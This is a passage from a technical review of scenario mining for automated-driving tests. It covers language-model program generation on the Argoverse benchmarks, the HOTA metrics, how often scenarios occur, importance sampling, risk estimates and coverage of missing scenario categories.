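| on_street | pedestrian 2 from second 4 to 10, pedestrian 3 from second 6 to 9 |
| jaywalkers | pedestrian 3 from second 6 to 9 |
| crossed | car from second 7 to 9, linked to pedestrian 3 |

The function in the fifth line uses an imaginary line that runs forward from the middle of each vehicle to 10 metres beyond its front. A pedestrian counts as crossing the vehicle's path from when the centre of their body passes this imaginary line until they are more than 5 metres to the side. Pedestrian 3 steps off the kerb at second 6, passes the line at second 7 and reaches the other kerb at second 9. The output marks the car as the referred object, meaning the one the sentence is about, and pedestrian 3 as a related object.

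If the benchmark's reference answer comes from the same function, the correct start time is second 7. A search that returns second 6 loses points, even though someone watching the video might say the scenario starts then, when the pedestrian enters the road.

### What the scores measure

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, measures whether a search marks the right road users in the right places at the right times. It is HOTA, a standard score for tracking software, calculated only over the period in which the scenario takes place. HOTA is the square root of the product of detection accuracy and association accuracy. Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Association accuracy measures how consistently the search follows the same road user over time.

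Suppose a scenario lasts four seconds, and a search marks the right car for six seconds that include those four. Detection accuracy and association accuracy are both 4/6, because a third of the marked track matches nothing, so HOTA-Temporal is 67 out of 100. A related score, HOTA-Track, ignores timing and would be 100. If the search marks the wrong car, both scores are zero.

*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evaluation averages HOTA over 19 levels of strictness, with the maximum accepted position error ranging from 1.9 metres down to 10 centimetres. For each description, the evaluation also computes the score at ten confidence thresholds for the tracks and keeps the best result. An engineer searching new logs has no reference answers for choosing the threshold, so the published scores somewhat overstate how well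 the search would work in practice.

Balanced accuracy is a simpler metric that averages the share of positive cases that the search recognises and the share of negative cases that it rejects. The cases can be single moments or entire logs. A search that labels every case positive gets 50%.

With tracks from perception software, RefProg's balanced accuracy for whole logs is 71.8%. This is the average of two shares: the share of matching logs it finds and the share of non-matching logs it rejects. That accuracy would be a serious limitation in a large fleet. If both shares were 71.8% and a scenario occurred in one log out of 1,000, the search would return nearly 400 wrong logs for each correct one.

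### Perception errors and language errors

The CVPR paper by Davidson and colleagues compares several methods on the same test logs. One keeps all objects of the type named in the query sentence. Another uses GPT-5 to solve the task without the function library. The predicted tracks in this comparison come from Le3DE2E, an earlier winner of an Argoverse competition.

| Method | HOTA-Temporal, predicted tracks | HOTA-Temporal, annotated tracks |
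|---|---|---|
| Mark every object | not reported | 13.3 |
| Keep objects of the named type | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare object images with the sentence | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 without the function library | 37.2 | not tested |
| RefProg | 50.1 | 64.8 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | 53.4 | not reported |

Running RefProg on the annotated tracks separates translation errors from perception errors. These tracks count as correct on the benchmark, yet RefProg still loses 35 points because of errors in the program or functions that cannot express the description. Replacing the annotated tracks with predicted ones lowers the score by another 15 points, so on this benchmark, turning sentences into programs loses more than twice as many points as imperfect perception.

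The split would be different with another tracker. Valeo4Cast tracks objects better overall than TransFusion, with a HOTA of 69.2 against 63.6, but RefProg scores only 41.7 with Valeo4Cast's tracks, compared with 48.1 with TransFusion's. A tracker's overall score is therefore not enough to choose one for scenario search.

The score also depends on which language model writes the programs. Programs by the small model Qwen-2.5-7B crashed in 18% of cases, and it scored 31.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs crashed least often, in 0.5% of cases, but it scored 46.1, below the 50.1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose programs crashed in 2.9% of cases. Fewer crashes don't guarantee a higher score, since a program that runs without an error may still search for the wrong thing.

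GPT-5 received the map and the same predicted tracks as RefProg, and wrote its code from scratch. It also had to answer all the descriptions for a log in a single request, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of the function library. The library probably helped RefProg a great deal, though, because it contains the definitions behind most of the reference answers.

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and the top three built on RefProg. The winners had the model process all the descriptions together and added a second language model agent to debug the programs. The runner-up, described in *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025), scored 52.4. It returned error messages to the model until the program ran, and explained the spatial functions more carefully.

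These improvements helped more with locating scenarios than with deciding whether a log contained them. In the results table on the project page for Carnegie Mellon University's *RefAV*, the winner's balanced accuracy for whole logs was 66.3%, compared with 68.3% for RefProg. All four teams that beat RefProg on HOTA-Temporal scored below it on this measure.

### How the programs go wrong

Reversed relations are among the most common errors. Given "bicycles in front of the car", a model may write code for cars behind the bicycles. The code may find the right moments but mark the cars instead of the bicycles. This hardly affects balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on which object is marked, but it greatly lowers the HOTA-Temporal score. In the jaywalking program, swapping the two arguments of `being_crossed_by` would make the program search for pedestrians with a vehicle passing in front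 of them, and the car would not appear in the results.

Other programs omit a condition that a human reader takes for granted. For "bicycles traveling against traffic", one model's program correctly selected bicycles heading in the opposite direction to the ego vehicle, but it did not require them to be on the ego vehicle's side of the road, so ordinary oncoming cyclists also matched. Cao and colleagues also list programs that use the wrong object type, confuse front with back or left with right, or set thresholds so strict that nothing passes.

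RefProg also fails on descriptions that its available functions can't express, such as those involving weather or lighting. Davidson and colleagues note that one can always add functions, but they don't consider this scalable. In the 2025 version, they instruct the model to write a program even if the functions are not expressive enough. An engineer who gets an empty result then can't tell from the output alone whether the scenario never happened or the program couldn't look for it.

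Ramdhan and colleagues object that RefProg's code can vary from one run to the next and that nobody verifies it before it runs. Their hand-written formulas avoid this. The scene graphs stay fixed once the vision model has added its answers, so the same search always gives the same result. They compared the vision model with human labels and found F1 scores of 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface (F1 combines precision and recall, and its best value is 1). Weather is therefore easy to recognise in images, and RefProg fails on it because of the missing function.

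### Why the 2026 scores are lower

The best score in the 2026 competition was 38.50, down from 53.4 in 2025. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the complete ranking, which also includes older methods. RefProg scored 26.27, compared with 50.15 in 2025. An entry called SM-Agent, the name under which the 2025 winners published their method, scored 23.25.

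The older methods' scores also dropped sharply, so the scores from the two years are not comparable and don't show that scenario search got worse. Weaker language models are unlikely to explain the drop. Cao and colleagues scored only 22.14 on the 2026 validation logs using the single-program approach with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet used for the 2025 result.

According to the code repository for *RefAV*, the organisers changed the test by increasing the number of annotated visual events from 120 to 600 and giving every description both positive and negative cases. RefProg's functions are poorly suited to visual events. These events may also affect the final score more than their number suggests, because the score is an average over distinct descriptions, and a generated description can cover many logs.

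The additional negative cases probably contributed too, since HOTA-Temporal depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases and balanced accuracy does not. For example, a search that recognises 80% of positive moments and raises a false alarm in 20% of negative ones, with one object involved each time, always has a balanced accuracy of 80%. Its detection accuracy is 67% if there is one negative moment for every positive one, but only 29% if there are nine. RefProg's results fit this pattern. Between 2025 and 2026, its HOTA-Temporal fell by 24 points, while its balanced accuracy fell by only 6 points for single moments and rose by 2 points for whole logs. The organisers have not published a breakdown showing how much each change contributed.

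### AutoMine step by step

AutoMine, the system by Cao and colleagues, came third in 2026 with a HOTA-Temporal of 36.38 and first in a separate ranking by balanced accuracy for single moments, with 77.21%. The team added its improvements one at a time and measured the effect on the validation logs:

| Version | HOTA-Temporal | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One program per description from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.14 | |
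| With repaired tracks | 24.04 | 1.90 |
| With improved and additional functions | 31.46 | 7.42 |
| With revision after trial runs | 33.96 | 2.50 |
| With reworded descriptions | 34.99 | 1.03 |

AutoMine repairs the tracks by joining fragments that probably belong to the same object and using a vision model to remove false detections. This step raised HOTA-Track by almost five points, more than twice its effect on HOTA-Temporal. Joining fragments mainly lengthens the tracks of objects the search had already found.

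The new functions account for more than half of the total gain. Some change existing checks to judge direction over several frames, so that one wrong heading does not decide the result. Some add manoeuvres such as U-turns. Others query a vision model about things that tracks do not contain, such as traffic lights, road surfaces or cargo attached to a vehicle. For questions about a particular road user, AutoMine draws a box around it in the full camera image, so the model can also use the surroundings. Cao and colleagues report a single gain for all these functions, so it is unclear how much of it came from the vision model.

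In the revision step, AutoMine runs the program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results, including the types of object found and the share of logs where none were found. The model then corrects the program or leaves it unchanged. This step exposes many reversed relations and wrong object types. However, an empty result may be correct for a rare scenario, and a model that assumes the thresholds are too strict could loosen them until the search returns something.

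Rewording the descriptions brought the smallest gain. Cao and colleagues allow only changes that preserve the meaning, and forbid replacing "passing" with "overtaking" or "stopped" with "parked". The measured gain depends on the order of the steps, and they report that rewording had little effect on the original baseline.

Deng and colleagues used a coding agent that looked up the functions itself, a second session that reviewed the code, and a vision model that discarded results it could not confirm. Despite the extra checking, they came eleventh with a score of 27.91, less than two points ahead of RefProg.

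### Shared functions

Almost all the 2025 queries were first written as programs using the 28 functions, and RefProg writes its programs with the same functions. The benchmark therefore partly tests whether a language model can reconstruct a query's original program from its wording. Running the correct program on the annotated tracks reproduces the reference answer exactly, including the effects of every arbitrary threshold in the functions. For example, "near" means within 10 metres by default in the library, and a method that used a different but equally sensible limit would lose points.

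Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but stress that RefProg has the harder task, because many sentences can correctly describe a given program, while far fewer programs fit a given sentence. Annotators also edited much of the code behind the reference answers, whereas RefProg's code runs as written. These differences explain why RefProg scores below 100, but they don't make the functions independent of the test.

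Better evidence comes from nuPrompt, a benchmark that another group built on the nuScenes driving dataset. For this test, Davidson and colleagues removed the RefProg functions that need a detailed map, replaced the list of object types and left the rest unchanged. RefProg scored 0.321 on the benchmark's main measure, AMOTA, an average of tracking accuracy on which higher is better. PromptTrack, the best earlier method, scored 0.259, although it was trained on data from the benchmark.

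Much of that lead comes from a different perception model. With PromptTrack's perception model, PETR, RefProg scored 0.265, and on a related measure, MOTA, it was slightly behind PromptTrack, with 0.274 against 0.280. So RefProg roughly equalled a specially trained method without any training on the new data. This shows that the functions are useful outside RefAV, but it shows less about how they handle complex interactions, because Davidson and colleagues describe earlier benchmarks of this kind as concerned mostly with static attributes, such as a vehicle's colour.

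The manually defined queries would be a more direct test, because nobody derived them from the functions. However, they made up only 1.2% of the 2025 benchmark, and the published results don't include a separate score for them. RefProg's score dropped in 2026, when there were five times as many visual events. This would be expected if the objection were right, although the new negative cases could have caused much of the drop. Until the organisers report scores for generated and manual queries separately, RefProg's 50.1 is best read as a result for scenarios that its functions can express.

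### Searching by similarity

A search can also compare the description directly with images, without programs. The model CLIP converts text and images into vectors that lie close together when the text matches the image. Davidson and colleagues cut each tracked object out of the camera images and compared the cut-outs with the description. With predicted tracks, this method scored 17.2, lower than keeping all objects of the right type. Each cut-out shows one object at one moment, so the comparison can't capture how the object moves or affects others.

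Similarity is more useful as a first filter. Chen and Greer (2026), in *SMc2f*, combine it with program search in three stages:

1. They divide each 15-second log into overlapping three-second windows, take five frames per camera from each, and average the frames' CLIP vectors. They keep the five windows closest to the description.
2. A language model writes a program for the tracks in those windows. As examples, it receives the ten most similar descriptions from a collection whose programs exactly reproduced the reference answers.
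3. A trained matcher compares the description with the path of each object found and discards poor matches.

On the 2025 version of the validation logs, the first stage raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.2 to 48.3, the examples raised it to 51.3, and the matcher raised it to 53.1. The 40.2 baseline is from Chen and Greer's rerun of RefProg, so these gains are more informative than a comparison with the competition scores. The examples seem to help most with spatial relations, where the model often swapped subject and object without them.

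The first stage can also miss scenarios permanently, because it keeps five windows from every log, whether or not the scenario occurs in that log, and the later stages never examine the rest. The matcher's input describes only the object's size, position and orientation relative to the ego vehicle. The matcher can learn to recognize a cut-in ahead of the ego vehicle, but when two other vehicles interact, its input describes only one of them.

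Filtering also cuts the time to search one log for one description from 42.7 to 24.4 seconds, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. Even at the faster rate, searching one hour of driving for one description would take more than an hour and a half on a single graphics card, although separate logs can run in parallel. In their 2025 version, Davidson and colleagues also called RefProg too inefficient for real-world use.

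### Searching for causes

The jaywalking program returns the car whether or not it reacted to the pedestrian. An engineer could also require the car to brake, but it might be braking for a red light. Test engineers often want to know whether one event caused the other, but the program shows only that they happened together.

NVIDIA's *CASCADE* dataset explicitly labels such causes. It consists of 2,066 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 11.5 hours. Annotators recorded what the ego vehicle and the relevant road users did and linked actions to whatever prompted them, so one can search for every clip in which the ego vehicle slowed down because of a pedestrian. One person annotated each clip and another reviewed it. The links are still human judgements based on recordings, and a driver may have had a reason that no camera captured.

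The dataset is the reference for NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*. The test has about 2,000 descriptions and more than 600 videos, and for each description a system must rank the videos by how well they match. The main score is R-Precision. If three videos match a description and two of them are among the first three results, the score is 2/3.

Each entry must finish within six hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. Comparing 2,000 descriptions with 600 videos means 1.2 million pairs, which leaves 18 milliseconds per pair. A system that needs 24 seconds per pair, like that of Chen and Greer, would be too slow, so entrants have to process each video once and then compare compact representations. Submissions closed on 20 November 2026. NVIDIA scheduled the final results to go to participants on 29 November and to be announced publicly at a NeurIPS workshop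 in Sydney.

Other datasets concentrate on the long tail, the many kinds of situation that each occur rarely. The test set of NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* consists of unusual scenarios mined from a large collection of driving data, with annotations that explain which road users matter and how the ego vehicle should behave. *SearchAD* (2026) is a dataset for finding rare images, with 90 classes and example images for the queries.

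Building such a dataset starts with finding the rare clips. For CASCADE, people picked more than 2,000 eventful clips by hand, such as those with construction zones, severe weather or another road user that the ego vehicle had to respond to. NVIDIA trained a classifier on these examples and used it to select about 30,000 candidates from roughly 300,000 clips. Annotators then labelled some of the candidates. The classifier tends to select clips that resemble the examples, so any kind of danger the curators did not recognise probably remains among the other 270,000.

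## Estimating how often scenarios occur and which are missing

Scenario search supplies situations to test, and the number of situations it finds is useful too. Engineers who know how often a scenario category occurs, and how its speeds and distances vary, can estimate how many people a driving system would injure per hour of driving. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, calculate the risk for one category C as

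risk(C) = exposure(C) × average probability of injury in a scenario from C

Exposure is the number of scenarios from a category per hour of driving. Simulating many scenarios with realistic parameter values gives the probability of injury. Adding up the risks of all categories gives the total risk. A scenario that belongs to two categories counts twice, so the sum is an upper limit unless one subtracts the overlap. The researchers want to replace experts' ratings of frequency, severity and controllability with measurements.

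### Exposure

The four hours of driving used to test the tag-based search contained 36 cut-ins, or 9 an hour. Another four hours on the same roads would probably contain a few more or fewer. If cut-ins happen independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of n events is λⁿe^(−λ)/n! and λ is the expected number in four hours. The 95% interval for λ runs from 25.2, where a count of 36 or more has a probability of 2.5%, to 49.8, where a count of 36 or fewer has the same probability. Dividing by four hours gives 6.3 to 12.5 cut-ins an hour. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much driving.

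De Gelder and colleagues used a larger set of recordings for their risk estimate. Twenty experienced drivers followed a prescribed 50-kilometre route, and in 63 hours the search found 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 an hour. The Poisson interval for this rate is 4.2 to 5.3, which doesn't overlap with the interval from the four hours. Both sets came from a car with three radars and one camera, but they covered different roads, and a Poisson interval accounts only for chance variation. The four hours were mostly on motorways, while the longer recordings also included urban and rural roads, and drivers cut in less often on rural roads.

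The rate wasn't constant within the 63 hours either. De Gelder and colleagues tested the hourly counts for three scenario categories against the Poisson formula, and a chi-squared test rejected it each time (p < 0.001). They suggest that the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. The uncertainty is then larger than the formula implies. For example, if the variance of the hourly counts is three times the Poisson value, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

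### Correcting for search errors

People had checked the 36 cut-ins against what happened on the road. Nobody did so for the 297, which are simply the results that the search returned. A search that misses real cut-ins makes the count too low, and false alarms make it too high. The correction is

true rate ≈ raw rate × precision / recall

In the four-hour test, precision and recall were both 92%, so false detections and misses cancelled out and the raw count was right. In other searches, they did not cancel out. In the 2026 test on German motorways by Roßberg and colleagues, the rules detected 147 changes of lane or speed, while annotators found 119, so the raw count was 24% too high. The camera-only search by Ramdhan and colleagues had a precision of 39% and a recall of 28% for cut-ins, so its raw count was about 28% too low.

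De Gelder and colleagues used the count of 297 cut-ins without correcting it. The best available correction factor is 1, but it is uncertain because precision and recall could each be anywhere between about 78% and 97%. At the extremes, the factor is 0.80 or 1.24, which gives a rate of 3.8 or 5.9 cut-ins an hour. With 63 hours of data, uncertainty about the search's accuracy can therefore matter more than chance variation in the count.

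Precision also depends on the traffic. The three false alarms in four hours amount to 0.75 an hour. At that rate, the same search's precision would drop from 92% to 55% on a road with only one real cut-in an hour. Engineers therefore have to check a sample of the results from each new set of logs.

Dividing by recall works only if the search misses all kinds of cut-in equally often, but the blind zones beside the car probably make it miss more of the close ones. Suppose the closest 5% of cut-ins cause all the injuries, and the search finds half of these and 95% of the others. Overall recall is then 93%, and dividing by it gives the correct total. But close cut-ins make up only 2.7% of the results instead of 5%, so the estimated risk is about half the true risk. Avoiding this error requires measuring recall separately for close and distant cut-ins.

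### Roads, weather and other drivers

De Gelder and colleagues recorded the 63 hours in daylight and good weather. They write that the data represent a driving system's operational design domain if the system will drive the same route in the same conditions, and that any other use needs extra arguments. The recordings also cover only 50 kilometres of road, so they contain the same junctions and slip roads repeatedly and are less informative than 63 hours suggests.

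If the recordings cover all the relevant types of road but in the wrong proportions, engineers can reweight them:

rate in use = sum over road types of [share of driving time × rate on that road type]

Suppose cut-ins occur 9 times an hour on motorways and once an hour elsewhere. A test route with equal time on both averages 5 an hour. For customers who spend a fifth of their driving time on motorways, the rate is 2.6 an hour. The same calculation can adjust for weather or time of day, but it can't supply a rate for conditions that nobody recorded.

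Some vehicles store data only when an event such as hard braking triggers the recorder, so their recordings contain far more hard braking than ordinary traffic does. In the StreetWise report, de Gelder and colleagues warn that simply combining these recordings with continuous ones gives inaccurate distributions. They also expect other road users to change how they respond to automated vehicles. For example, if an automated car leaves a larger gap than human drivers do, more people may cut in, and recordings of human drivers can't be used to estimate how many.

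### Parameter distributions

A rate of 4.71 cut-ins an hour doesn't show how dangerous they are. De Gelder and colleagues describe each cut-in by three numbers: the gap when the other vehicle enters the lane, that vehicle's speed, and the speed of the ego vehicle. Replaying only the 297 recorded combinations would leave out many plausible ones in between. The researchers therefore fit a continuous distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded scenario and averages the curves:

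f(x) = 1/(N·hᵈ) × sum over recorded scenarios of K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios, d is the number of parameters, K is the bell curve and h is its width. To generate a new cut-in, the software picks a recorded one at random and shifts its three values by random amounts that depend on h. A large h blurs real features of the data, while a small h produces scenarios that nearly copy the recorded ones. The researchers choose h by leaving out each scenario in turn and finding the width at which the remaining scenarios best predict the ones left out.

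This method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it is less reliable at the edge of the data, where the gaps are shortest and there are few recordings. If the shortest recorded gap is 6 metres, the estimated probability of a 3-metre gap depends almost entirely on h. De Gelder and colleagues also describe an alternative from extreme value theory, which fits a separate distribution (the generalised Pareto distribution) to the values beyond a threshold. This focuses the fit on the dangerous values, but it leaves even fewer recordings to fit, and the analyst has to choose the threshold.

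The choice of parameters can also exclude a hazard. In the simulated cut-ins, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed. In the category where the vehicle ahead brakes, the ego vehicle starts at its normal following distance. The simulations therefore never include a driver who cuts in closely and then brakes.

### Importance sampling

Few cut-ins end in a collision, so most simulations drawn from f show only that nothing happened. Importance sampling simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road and then gives each one a smaller weight:

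collision probability ≈ (1/N) × sum over N simulations of [R(x) × f(x)/g(x)]

R(x) is 1 if the simulation with parameter values x ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The density f describes how common these values are on the road, and g describes how common they are in the simulations.

Suppose 1% of cut-ins are very close, a tenth of these end in a collision, and no others do. The true collision probability is then 0.001. With ordinary sampling, a thousand simulations contain one collision on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. With importance sampling, half of the thousand simulations could be very close cut-ins, of which about 50 end in a collision. Very close cut-ins are 50 times as common in these simulations as on the road, so each collision counts as 1/50, and the estimate is 50 × 1/50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate, compared with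 about 100% for ordinary sampling, which would need about 53,000 simulations to be as precise.

To find out which scenarios are dangerous, De Gelder and colleagues first simulate 10,000 scenarios drawn from f and rank them by the shortest time to collision. They then fit g to the 200 worst cases, again with bell curves, and draw the next scenarios from g.

The weights correct for deliberately choosing dangerous cases, but not for errors in f. In the example, if 2% of real cut-ins are very close instead of 1%, the true risk is twice the estimate, no matter how many simulations the engineers run. The method can also miss a danger that none of the first 10,000 simulations came near, because g then assigns almost no probability to that region.

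### Adding up the categories

De Gelder and colleagues applied the method to a simple model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A simulated driver takes over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds. They defined risk as the expected number of collisions per hour that result in a moderate or worse injury. They calculated the probability of injury with a formula that other researchers had fitted to 1,406 rear-end crashes.

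| Scenario category | Found in 63 hours | Per hour | Risk per hour | Hours per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 5.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 175,000 |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 57,000 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.62 | 7.68 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 billion |

The three risks add up to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, or one in about 43,000 hours. Cut-ins account for three quarters of this total, although braking ahead is more than four times as common. This is because the simulated driver prevents more than 97% of the expected injuries when the vehicle ahead brakes, but hardly ever has time to prevent them in a cut-in.

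For scenarios where a vehicle ahead brakes, the statistical error from the simulations is nearly half the risk estimate, and for scenarios with slower vehicles it is about as large as the estimate itself. To add the uncertainty from limited recordings, de Gelder and colleagues repeatedly draw random selections from the recorded scenarios and recalculate the risk. This takes little computation with importance sampling, because a new selection changes the weights but not the simulated outcomes. The resulting margin of error covers limited data and limited simulation, but not several other errors they list, such as scenarios the search missed, unrealistic simulations and recordings from the wrong conditions.

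The researchers also repeated the simulations with weak brakes, as on a slippery road. This made the risk when the vehicle ahead brakes about 50 times as high. The higher risk applies only while the road is slippery, so engineers have to multiply it by the share of driving time spent on slippery roads. This is valid only if people drive the same way on slippery roads as on dry ones. If drivers leave larger gaps in the rain or brake more often, engineers need exposure figures and distributions from recordings made in rain.

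Real driving systems are far more complex than this model, and three categories are too few to describe traffic. De Gelder and colleagues suggest starting from an existing list of 67 categories, but leave open how many more a complex operational design domain requires. Any category missing from the list is counted as zero in the sum.

### What an empty search shows

A rare category may never appear in the recordings, but its absence still limits how common it can be. If a category occurs λ times an hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This probability drops to 5% when λn = 3.0, so the upper 95% limit for the rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three").

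The 850 Argoverse recordings that Ramdhan and colleagues searched last about 3.5 hours and contain no stopped school bus with its sign out. Even if the recordings were a random sample of driving, the rule of three would only show that such a bus appears at most once every 70 minutes on average. Showing that a category occurs less than once in a million hours would take three million hours of driving without a case.

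The rule assumes a constant rate, independent events and a search that finds every occurrence. If recall is 50%, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A rule-based search has zero recall for a category that nobody has defined, so an empty result sets no limit on how often that category occurs.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, approach the same question through the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to see every type at least once. They grouped motorway scenarios from highD with a neural network and measured how common each group was. They then added an imaginary category of a chosen rarity and let a computer draw categories at random until all had appeared. After 100,000 repetitions, they took the number of draws that was enough in 95% of cases.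 The table compares their results with those for an artificial data set from earlier work:

| Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 15 (artificial data) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of the results are close to the rule of three for the rarest category involved. The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 probably comes from a group with only one member. The network learned the groups from 9,841 scenarios, so such a group has a share of about 1 in 10,000, for which the rule gives roughly 30,000. The 9,841 scenarios pass the test for a new category of 1 in 1,000 with 64 groups but fail it with 128. Roßberg and colleagues report that they have no reliable measure for choosing the number of groups. They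 had also balanced the data so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so the measured shares are not those of real traffic.

A larger problem is that the test adds only one unknown category. Suppose there are 100 unknown categories, each making up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. After 30,000 recorded scenarios, each category has a 5% chance of still being unseen, so about five are missing on average. The chance that the recordings contain all 100 is only 0.6%.

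### Categories seen only once

The number of categories that appear exactly once in the data gives an idea of how much is missing. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate from their wartime work on the Enigma cipher:

probability that the next scenario belongs to an unseen category ≈ categories seen once / number of scenarios

This works because a scenario removed at random from the data can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its category is new to the remaining data only if it was the sole example, so the share of such scenarios estimates how often the next real scenario will belong to a new category. If 10,000 scenarios include 40 categories with a single example, the estimate is 0.4%. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this probability the missing mass, and one minus the missing mass, here 99.6%, the sample coverage. At about 30 scenarios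 an hour, the combined rate of the three categories above, a vehicle would meet a new category roughly every eight hours.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software testing, where a program generates random inputs and each new behaviour counts as a new species. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. The inputs weren't independent, because the testing tool chose them partly based on earlier discoveries. Driving data aren't independent either, so this result is encouraging. Böhme also has a version for inputs that belong to several species at once, which suits overlapping scenarios.

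*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) describes the standard theory, which assumes independent samples from one unknown distribution. Driving logs break this assumption because a single traffic jam or set of roadworks can supply dozens of similar scenarios. A category that the fleet met on only one occasion may therefore be counted many times instead of once, which makes the estimate of the missing mass too low. Even with independent samples, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable for every possible distribution, however much data there is.

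The estimate is also hard to apply in practice because a rule-based search can't find a category that nobody has defined. The neural network of Roßberg and colleagues can't either, because it assigns every scenario to the nearest existing group. Engineers therefore need a step that can add new categories, such as having people review the stretches of driving that match no definition.

Suppose such a step exists, and that 1% of all scenarios belong to 100,000 rare categories, each with a share of 1 in 10 million. After a million scenarios, about 9,000 of these categories have appeared exactly once, and the estimate of 0.9% for the missing mass is correct. But reducing the missing mass to half of the original 1% takes almost seven million scenarios. One example of a category is also too few to estimate a usable distribution of its speeds and distances.

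The estimate also doesn't show which categories are missing or how dangerous they are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results on the missing mass apply to the unseen events as a whole, not to each one. In the cruise control study, the average risk was about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per scenario. If 0.9% of scenarios were of unseen kinds, they would add nothing to that risk if they were all harmless, but if one in a thousand of them caused an injury, they would add 9 × 10⁻⁶ per scenario, more than ten times the known risk.

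### Measures of coverage

Coverage measures compare the data with a fixed list, so they don't have to estimate unknown scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues (2024) check whether every tag that matters for the operational design domain occurs often enough in every scenario category. For each pair of tag and category, they divide the number of scenarios found by a required number n, cap the result at 100%, and average over all pairs. With 18 tags and ten categories on the highD recordings, coverage was 100% for n = 10, and the rarest pair had 12 examples. None of the 18 tags concerned weather, light or road layout, so the result would be the same if every recording came from a sunny day. Errors in the scenario search also affect coverage, since false alarms can hide real gaps.

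Another measure of completeness, used in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios* (de Gelder, 2022), is the expected error between the fitted distribution and the real one, with a smaller error meaning more complete data. De Gelder bases the error on the squared difference between the two curves, added up over all parameter values. Common values dominate this sum because the curves are almost zero at the dangerous end of the range. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten for the shortest gaps may therefore still have a small total error.

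In *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023), Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues measure how much of the parameter space the recordings fill. They represent each scenario as a point, draw an ellipsoid around it and calculate the combined volume of the ellipsoids. As more scenarios are added, new ellipsoids increasingly overlap with old ones and the volume levels off. They fit a curve to predict its final value. Using 13,599 pairs of entry and exit speeds from the inD drone recordings of German intersections, they estimated that the volume had reached 81.52% of this value.

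The prediction holds only for the chosen parameters and the conditions in the data. Glasmacher and colleagues note that daytime recordings can be complete only for daytime driving. When they used a data set of about 1.6 million trajectories, the curve didn't settle, because rare recording errors kept adding new volume. Such errors also affect the Good–Turing estimate, because a faulty track that resembles no real manoeuvre counts as a category seen once.

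Databases are hard to compare if they describe the same manoeuvre with different parameters. Schuldes and colleagues consider a shared parameter space important for any argument about coverage, so they built one into their database.

Recent work still depends on a list. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how fully a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a list of all possible hazards, so nobody can calculate this coverage directly. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the PEGASUS project systematically varies the parameters of logical scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. This can show that the tests cover the listed scenarios thoroughly, but not that the list includes enough scenarios.

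*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, first checks whether the data have realistic proportions, then whether they contain all the required combinations of conditions. The order matters because data added to correct the proportions also change the mix of combinations. A similar conflict arises in driving data when a team records extra hours in heavy rain to fill a gap. Coverage improves, but the combined data exaggerate how often it rains. Engineers can resolve this by keeping the extra recordings out of the exposure estimate.

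Even full coverage doesn't yield a risk figure. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain that coverage measures how much of the scenario list the tests have reached, while risk depends on how often each part of the list occurs and how often the system fails there. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults improves a test report much more than it improves safety. They add that scenario tests can support a risk estimate if the calculation includes how common scenarios are within and across categories. The sum by de Gelder and colleagues includes this for the categories it contains.

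### The cost of more data

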